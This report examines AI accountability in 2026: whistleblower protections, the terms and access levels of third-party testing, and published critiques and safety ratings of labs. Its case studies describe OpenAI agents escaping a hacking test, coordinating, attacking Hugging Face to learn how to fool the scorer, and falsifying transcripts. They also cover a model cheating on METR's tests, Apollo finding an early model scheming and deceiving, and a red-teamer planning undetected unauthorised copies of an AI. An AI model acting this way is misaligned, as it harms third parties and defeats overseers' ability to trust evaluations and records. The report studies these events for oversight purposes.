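California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. The company must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone as sincere as Blake Lemoine, with evidence as weak as his, could therefore report a danger and still have no claim if the company punished him.

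Ganz and Koch think such a channel should be independent of the company's executives and lawyers, and preferably controlled by the board. SB 53 doesn't require this, so the company's legal department could run the channel.

How well a company's promises protect its staff depends on who enforces them. The European Commission has enforced the Code since August 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains that in California, employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but only the attorney general can seek the $1 million fines. Those fines apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and violations of a company's own safety framework. They don't apply when a company fails to send an employee her monthly update, so she would probably have to go to court herself. If a company promises more than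 the law requires, as OpenAI did when it set up an anonymous hotline for all staff before SB 53 existed, it mostly has to police itself. That might change if the company wrote the promise into its safety framework, because SB 53 makes the framework binding.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, at any company and in any state. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report it to a manager, a federal agency or any member of Congress. An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. Unlike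 the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to amend it. One of them, Karl Koch, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps AI insiders raise concerns. Their July 2026 analysis draws on research by that group and CARMA, a think tank on AI risk. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. No existing federal whistleblower law has this requirement.

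Removing the wording would lose little. It has a sensible purpose, since a danger the company has already dealt with isn't worth reporting, but a danger dealt with properly would hardly still be substantial.

Their other main proposals are:

- protect people who test a model under a written agreement, even if the developer doesn't employ or pay them
- cover violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53
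- include equity when calculating back pay
- fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion
- stop employers from using an employee's visa against her
- presume that any reprisal within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise

The 90-day rule, taken from another California law, would suit employees who rarely report concerns better than safety staff, whose job is to report them. A researcher who reports a serious concern every two months would always be within the 90-day window, so the company would have to justify any action it took against her.

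The group also proposes protecting people who go public if they have tried other channels without success, reasonably believe those channels would be futile, or face an imminent and serious danger. But Ganz and Koch, who helped write the proposals, advise against such protection in their own guide from the same month because it has no precedent in the United States. The difference may be tactical, since a provision that is good law in principle can still prevent a bill from passing.

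Two other federal measures have competed with Grassley's bill. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower provisions. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would also override for three years state laws on developing AI models, which could suspend parts of SB 53. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but employees would be able to report violations of fewer AI rules.

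None of these measures had become law by the beginning of December. Grassley tried in late September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence bill as still under negotiation as of 1 December. It also relays a report that Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

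### Three people and one release

In a hypothetical case, a large developer in California is about to release a model that its tests suggest could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has followed its framework, described the tests accurately and decided to accept the risk. Three people separately warn a federal agency, and the company punishes each of them.

| Person | California law today | Federal bill as introduced | Federal bill with the proposed amendments |
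|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the company | Protected by SB 53 | Protected, if she had reason to think the company responded inadequately | Protected |
| Evaluator employed by an outside testing organisation | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected against the developer | Protected |
| Company engineer outside the safety team | Unprotected by either statute | Protected, on the same condition as the researcher | Protected |

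If the danger were psychological harm to thousands of users instead of a weapon, the researcher would lose her protection under SB 53 as well. If the engineer worked in Illinois, that state's general law would probably protect her in both cases.

The evaluator's position is the least certain. She works for the testing organisation, and the developer can punish her without dismissing her, by cutting off her access or ending the partnership. The federal bill would cover her if the developer had hired her directly as an independent contractor. California counts some client companies as employers, and Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check that their contractors' practices comply. A court would have to decide whether California's law protects an evaluator like her.

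The history of financial whistleblowing suggests such gaps matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. Gitau and colleagues report that the government dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees.

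All three could have other options. American courts sometimes award damages to employees whose firing violates a clearly established public policy, and firing someone for warning the government about a biological weapon seems a good candidate. But the result depends on the court and the facts, so this is a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a career.

### The case for narrower protection

The most serious drawback of protecting more people and more kinds of report is the risk to trade secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model or methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, and dangerous knowledge could spread. This is a good argument against protecting disclosures no matter who receives them, but the federal bill doesn't do that. Lawmakers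 could reduce the risk further by protecting sensitive reports only when they go to a designated government office with secure systems.

Restricting reports to one office also has a drawback, because that office might ignore them. Letting employees go to Congress as well gives them a second chance, but it sends secrets to hundreds of congressional offices that may not be equipped to keep them. A reasonable compromise would be to let an employee tell Congress that she has made a report, but keep the technical details with the original office.

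Extending SB 53's protection from staff who work on risk to thousands of other engineers would bring in more mistaken reports, because risk staff are probably better at telling a dangerous model from a harmless one. A few employees might also report something only because they expected to be fired. However, the reasonable-belief standard leaves the weakest claims unprotected, and a confidential report does little damage when it is wrong, so such reports are worth receiving even if most are mistaken. SB 53 also lets a company dismiss an employee who has made a report for unrelated conduct, although the company has to prove its reasons.

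Supporters of broad protection often cite its success against fraud. Ganz and Koch report that in other industries, whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. Fraud leaves false records that an investigator can check, so these figures are a better guide to reports of skipped tests and misleading system cards than to predictions of disaster.

Protection also does little good if whoever receives the warning can't evaluate it or act on it. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive reports to have technical experts, and think an agency's power to act matters as much as the protection itself. SB 53 lets a safety researcher warn California's attorney general about a lawful but dangerous release. But its fines are only for violations, so they wouldn't apply to that release.

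## What can third-party testers establish when the developer sets the terms?

Third-party testers can establish a lot about how a model behaves, but usually much less about whether its developer made sound decisions. Most work by invitation, so the developer can choose the questions, the evidence and the deadline. They often have technical skills that an attorney general's office lacks, but they can't compel a company to hand over documents.

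### How an assessment is arranged

Before an invited assessment begins, the testers and the developer agree on which version of the model the testers may use, which internal records they may read, and how long they have. They also agree on what the testers must keep secret, who pays them, whether the developer reviews their report, and what the testers may publish if the two sides disagree.

Each term can distort the result differently. Too little time makes testers miss dangers, payment gives them a reason to please the client, and a right to block publication changes which reports the public sees. Suppose testers write ten honest reports and four of them describe a serious problem. If developers block two of those four, the public sees six favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, and the favourable share rises from 60% to 75%. Each published report is as accurate as before, but the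 lack of an unfavourable report is now very weak evidence that a system is safe.

A right to edit is more troubling for someone reading a single report, because it lets the developer soften the testers' conclusions.

### What each level of access supports

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. Each level adds to the one before:

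| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers and written reasoning, with safeguards on or off | Its standing instructions, its safeguards, the topics left out of its training, and brief statements about internal tests | Whether it has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
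| AL2 | Retrain it on examples of their own, and see how probable it finds each possible next word | How the developer ran its own tests, and the settings used | A more reliable estimate of the most it can do, and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal calculations | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate estimate, including abilities it may be hiding, and whether the developer's reported results match its records |

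At the first level, testers can prove a model dangerous much more easily than they can prove it safe. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. Testers who run it 500 times have a 61% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and they would need about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. More runs won't help if the behaviour appears only after an unusual request that nobody thinks to try. Retraining the model can reveal an ability hidden by its learned refusals, which is one reason the second level supports firmer conclusions.

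Testers also need enough time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that fail. They also warn that one kind of access rarely replaces another. A tester who has a full description of the training data but can only prompt the model may still be unable to find a hidden flaw.

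Developers have reasons to limit access. A competitor could use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, and evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues still think AL2 is feasible, because developers can provide most of it through a controlled connection that keeps the model on their own servers. They knew of no outside evaluator who had received the deepest access to a closed model by January 2026. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed access that companies granted privately.

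None of the levels of access includes the emails or meeting notes that would show why a company decided to release a model. Even a tester with complete access to the model might not be able to tell whether executives had ignored a warning about it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what OpenAI's agents did, and why, when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computers, when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them on contract from Redwood Research.

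On 29 July the testers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to examine: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.

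The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned only two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out in drafts. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the broad scope and terms of the work. According to the investigators, it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts they mark in the text. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

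OpenAI gave the third-party testers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The testers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Their records were unusually rich, but they had less access to this model than even AL1 would give.

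The investigators' method of checking for missing records would be useful in other investigations. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion, and such a search could easily miss relevant agents. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which were in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, many of the 100 messages would have had no matching transcript. The check would not detect the removal of both a transcript and its messages, but it made selective disclosure much harder.

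### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had an impossible task. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of making contact. They attacked because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never made this check.

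At least a fifth of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale. In every case they saw, the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. This is less sinister than trying to deceive OpenAI's staff, but a falsified record can mislead a person just as well.

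If the agents had only tried to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough. But they attacked other systems to hide their cheating, so OpenAI should change how it trains models, sets tests and protects its records.

### What OpenAI's own report covers

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the outsiders' report to 91. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from the first signs of trouble in May to the company's response in late July. The outsiders explain much more about the agents' motives and how they organised themselves. They also say the agents were instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt.

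The most important evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes only from OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took the system offline and added protections. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day.

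Resuming the tests so soon looks like a mistake, but that judgment depends on what the people who approved it knew. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communications at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An outside investigator would want to know who approved the restart, what they had read, and whether anyone had asked them to wait. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue those questions under their agreement. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing facts, but readers can't tell whether it left out worse ones.

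Hugging Face provided a third source, an analysis it had published on 29 July with evidence from its own systems. The company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not control those records, so they are a valuable check. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts support that date. Few assessments have such a check, because most unreleased models leave no trace outside the developer.

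### How independent was the investigation?

Critics objected to the terms more than to the findings. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the new details about the agents scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of LawAI, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, like the one that investigates American plane crashes. It would investigate only after a defined trigger, limit its inquiry to the incident, protect certain confidential information and work with outside experts such as METR.

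By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Officials can have the power to demand records and still not ask for the right ones. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour could end up building the company's defence. They want investigators to look at the environment where the agents ran and at management's decisions.

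This objection applies strongly to OpenAI's agreement with the METR team, because most of the seven questions were about the agents. OpenAI added a question about whether the test contributed to the behaviour, and the answer helped explain the attack. But attributing the attack to impossible tasks also draws some attention away from the people who chose to run them.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but denied that their report was truly independent, arguing that their access to future incidents and free computing depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and they say this influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but they stand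 by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher, but the report still reflects badly on OpenAI, since it describes hundreds of the company's agents attacking another company. The terms probably restricted what the investigators could examine more than they distorted the findings.

The investigators worried more about their own methods. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". A competitor's model would have reduced the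 danger of collusion, but OpenAI would probably have refused to send its transcripts to one. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines might have avoided both problems, perhaps with less accurate results.

### Three assessments before release

METR worked under a more restrictive agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol itself. It signed an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor their tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

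METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |
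| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied on OpenAI for some of its evidence, and OpenAI also had the right to block publication.

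METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR added that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. It said that a test before release can't establish whether such a model had actually improved or was hiding its faults, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

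AISI, a government body, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers often change their safeguards in response to what testers find, so the public may receive a version that no outsider has checked. Testers who get past the first version have shown that it was weak, but only another test can show that the developer's repair works.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic said it had since fixed a fault in that version, and it released a later one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but Apollo's results applied only to the version it had tested. Readers therefore had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that it had solved the problem.

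### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a released model without an invitation can choose their own questions and publish what they like, but the company may ban or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, in which a company would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Protecting accounts matters because a ban can end a project without a lawsuit. A university or another trusted body could vouch for genuine researchers to stop impostors from claiming the same protection.

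At the time, companies' promises mostly covered traditional security research, such as looking for ways to steal customers' data. They gave less protection to people who tried to draw dangerous answers out of a model. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Even a complete safe harbour would not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records.

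*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for researchers to report flaws, programmes at each company that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer that might be affected. A request that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one company could leave users of the other models exposed.

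Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI did this on 6 July, when it privately reported a flaw that its agents had found in another company's software, and it later helped that company test the repairs. Publishing early would have helped attackers, as it would with the serious flaws that curl handles in private.

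A company could abuse the arrangement by never finishing the repair, so the two sides should agree on a deadline. Until then, the finder can usually say that a flaw exists and how serious it is. Choosing the deadline may be harder for AI models than for ordinary software, because a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a weakness and can't always be sure the retraining worked.

Outsiders can also investigate a model without using it, by following the traces it leaves in public. The researchers who exposed the agents on the German wiki DseWiki worked from the site's edit history. Simon Willison, a programmer who summarised their timeline, notes that the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June and stopped on 22 June. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further findings in September. The wiki researchers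 didn't need OpenAI's permission to read or publish the edits, but they could only infer why the edits stopped, whereas an invited investigator could have asked.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

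METR had already tried something similar for the pilot study that produced its catalogue of 44 agent incidents. A red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to run an unauthorised copy of an AI system without getting caught. An outsider who could only send prompts would have struggled to learn which of the company's defences he had to evade.

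By December both companies had begun to keep their promises. OpenAI had signed up METR and three other organisations, though it could still withhold some material. Anthropic had reached an agreement with METR and named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

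Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The danger is real, because Accenture could lose much more than a fee if a harsh report damaged the partnership. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. That would remove one source of pressure, although a non-profit could still lose its access.

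An embedded evaluator would be well placed to find out why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, but only if the agreement let her read the relevant messages and publish what she found. She would also need staff to speak candidly, which may be harder at OpenAI since it dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's investigation, in October. After months of working alongside the staff, she might also come to share their assumptions, which is less likely for an outsider on a short visit.

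### Questions to ask of a report called independent

A careful report should let its readers answer most of these questions:

- Who chose the questions, and what did the agreement exclude? If it excluded management's decisions, a favourable report is no evidence that they were sound.
- Did the testers examine the version that the public received, with its final safeguards?
- Who selected the records, and how did the testers look for missing ones?
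- How long did the testers have, and which planned tests did they drop?
- Who paid for the work, and what other business or future access could the testers lose?
- Could the developer edit or block the report? If so, what did it change, and does the text mark each cut?
- Which conclusions depend on statements by the developer that the testers couldn't check?
- If the report leaves out details to protect users, when will the testers publish them?

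## How reliable are published critiques and safety ratings?

Published critiques are fairly reliable when they compare a company's written promises with its published records. They are much less reliable about what happened inside the company, or why. Safety ratings have the same weakness because raters also rely largely on what companies choose to disclose.

### One allegation, step by step

Outsiders usually build a critique by identifying a company's commitment or claim, finding evidence of whether the company lived up to it, showing the gap, and asking the company to respond. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and that it therefore violated SB 53, the California law that had made such frameworks binding five weeks earlier.

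The commitment was in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with High capability in cybersecurity. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The evidence came from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the model on professional hacking exercises, flaws in real web applications, and long operations against a simulated network. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capability but would treat it as High as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

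According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards against a misbehaving model in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. The model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed with that result. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

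If the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on two questions:

| What the framework means | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model with High cyber capability needs the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| Only models that also have long-range autonomy need them | No breach | Breach |

The critics disputed OpenAI's answer to both. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The system card gives this argument some support, because it describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". But neither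 phrase specifies a length of time, so they don't show that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

OpenAI's defence is weakest on timing. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, so OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release. Instead, it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour on the day of the release, in a document it published itself. OpenAI may always have intended the narrower rule, but outsiders can't rely on a rule if the company can wait until it becomes inconvenient to explain what it means.

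California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official ruling on the allegation is publicly known. The critics showed, with OpenAI's partial agreement, that an important safety rule was unclear and that the release depended on the company's own reading of it. They did not prove that OpenAI broke the law, and even a proven breach would not have shown that the model was dangerous.

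Five months later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the same two groups went further and told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level. Calvin called this his reading of the framework and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. This was fair, because OpenAI had the test results and he didn't. OpenAI soon disclosed that its Astra model might reach Critical, which made the critics' general worry look reasonable but did not show that they were right about the models in the attack.

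### Turning promises into percentages

A rating judges many promises by many companies against the same standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which the team took from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

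The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

The first criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks described in the research literature. Anthropic's framework scored 50%. It covered biological and similar weapons and the automation of AI research, and addressed cyberattacks to some extent, but the raters found that it left out persuasion and loss of control. Anthropic scored 25% on a second criterion, whether the company justifies what it leaves out. It had said that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include, and the raters replied that this was a reason to study the risk more.

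These two criteria have equal weight, so together they give Anthropic 37.5% for covering known risks. That result makes up 40% of the score for identifying risks. Another 20% depends on looking for unknown risks, where Anthropic scored 0%, and the last 40% on *risk modelling*, or working out step by step how a danger could cause harm, where it scored about 28.5%:

0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 ≈ 26%

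Averaging this score with Anthropic's scores in the other three groups (21%, 41% and 49%) gives it an overall score of 34%, the highest of the 12 companies. OpenAI came second with 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best promise any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%.

The difference between first and second place is too small to mean much. The first criterion counts for 5% of the total, so reducing Anthropic's score on it from 50% to 25% would lower its total by 1.25 points and eliminate its lead. A reviewer could also defend a higher score, because Anthropic's framework covers automated AI research, which the study elsewhere treats as an example of a loss-of-control risk. The larger gap between Anthropic and Cohere does not depend on any single judgement.

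Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can find such problems themselves, as well as mistakes. For example, the text gives OpenAI's score on the first criterion as 63%, but the full table shows that it scored 75% on that criterion and that 63% is its average for the first two.

A low percentage does not mean that a company is unsafe. The standard is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it publishes. For instance, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. The raters also focus more on whether a promise exists than on whether it is good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

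Frameworks also change faster than studies of them. Anthropic's score is for a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, current harms, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling much more powerful systems. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

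Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Some of the evidence comes from sources that companies don't control, such as outside benchmarks, press reports and a record of incidents. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest "largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures", with a survey to fill gaps. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Ruth's employer in the earlier example had published its false system card, the panel would probably have given the company credit for a test it never finished.

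Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. This can count against them twice, because the panel has less evidence about them and answering is itself an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy for good reasons and still run careful tests, so the grade partly measures agreement with a political position.

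Readers also can't see how much the seven experts disagreed, since their individual grades are confidential. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, which could reflect worse conduct or the institute's addition of two indicators and a new panel member.

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to judge safety frameworks. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who rely on each other, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the ratings were independent.

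The two ratings rank some other companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's panel put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues counted only promises in the companies' frameworks, and Meta's were more explicit. The panel also considered research, testing and other conduct. Stelling and colleagues' rating is therefore better for finding out what a company has committed to do, and the panel's for getting a broad impression of its public record.

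### A critique built partly on private statements

Promises that were never written down are much harder to assess. In late 2025, AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued that Anthropic had won the trust of safety-minded staff and donors with assurances it did not keep. His evidence ranged from public documents to other people's memories of conversations.

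One of his main charges is that Dario Amodei said privately that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company later did. Anthropic has released models that were among the most capable in the world. What Amodei promised is less clear, because two people can leave the same conversation disagreeing about whether they heard a promise, a hope or a description of current plans. Even if he broke a clear promise, that would not show he was insincere when he made it, because he may have changed his mind as competitors advanced.

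Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Quoted alone, that reason sounds like a promise not to release leading models.

Samin's complaint about non-disparagement agreements has firmer support, because a member of Anthropic's leadership had already confirmed that the company used them. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked staff to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Readers could not check this, but Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then replied on the forum. He said the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, that this conflicted with its mission, and that it was removing them. He added that, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had never tied the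 terms to vested equity.

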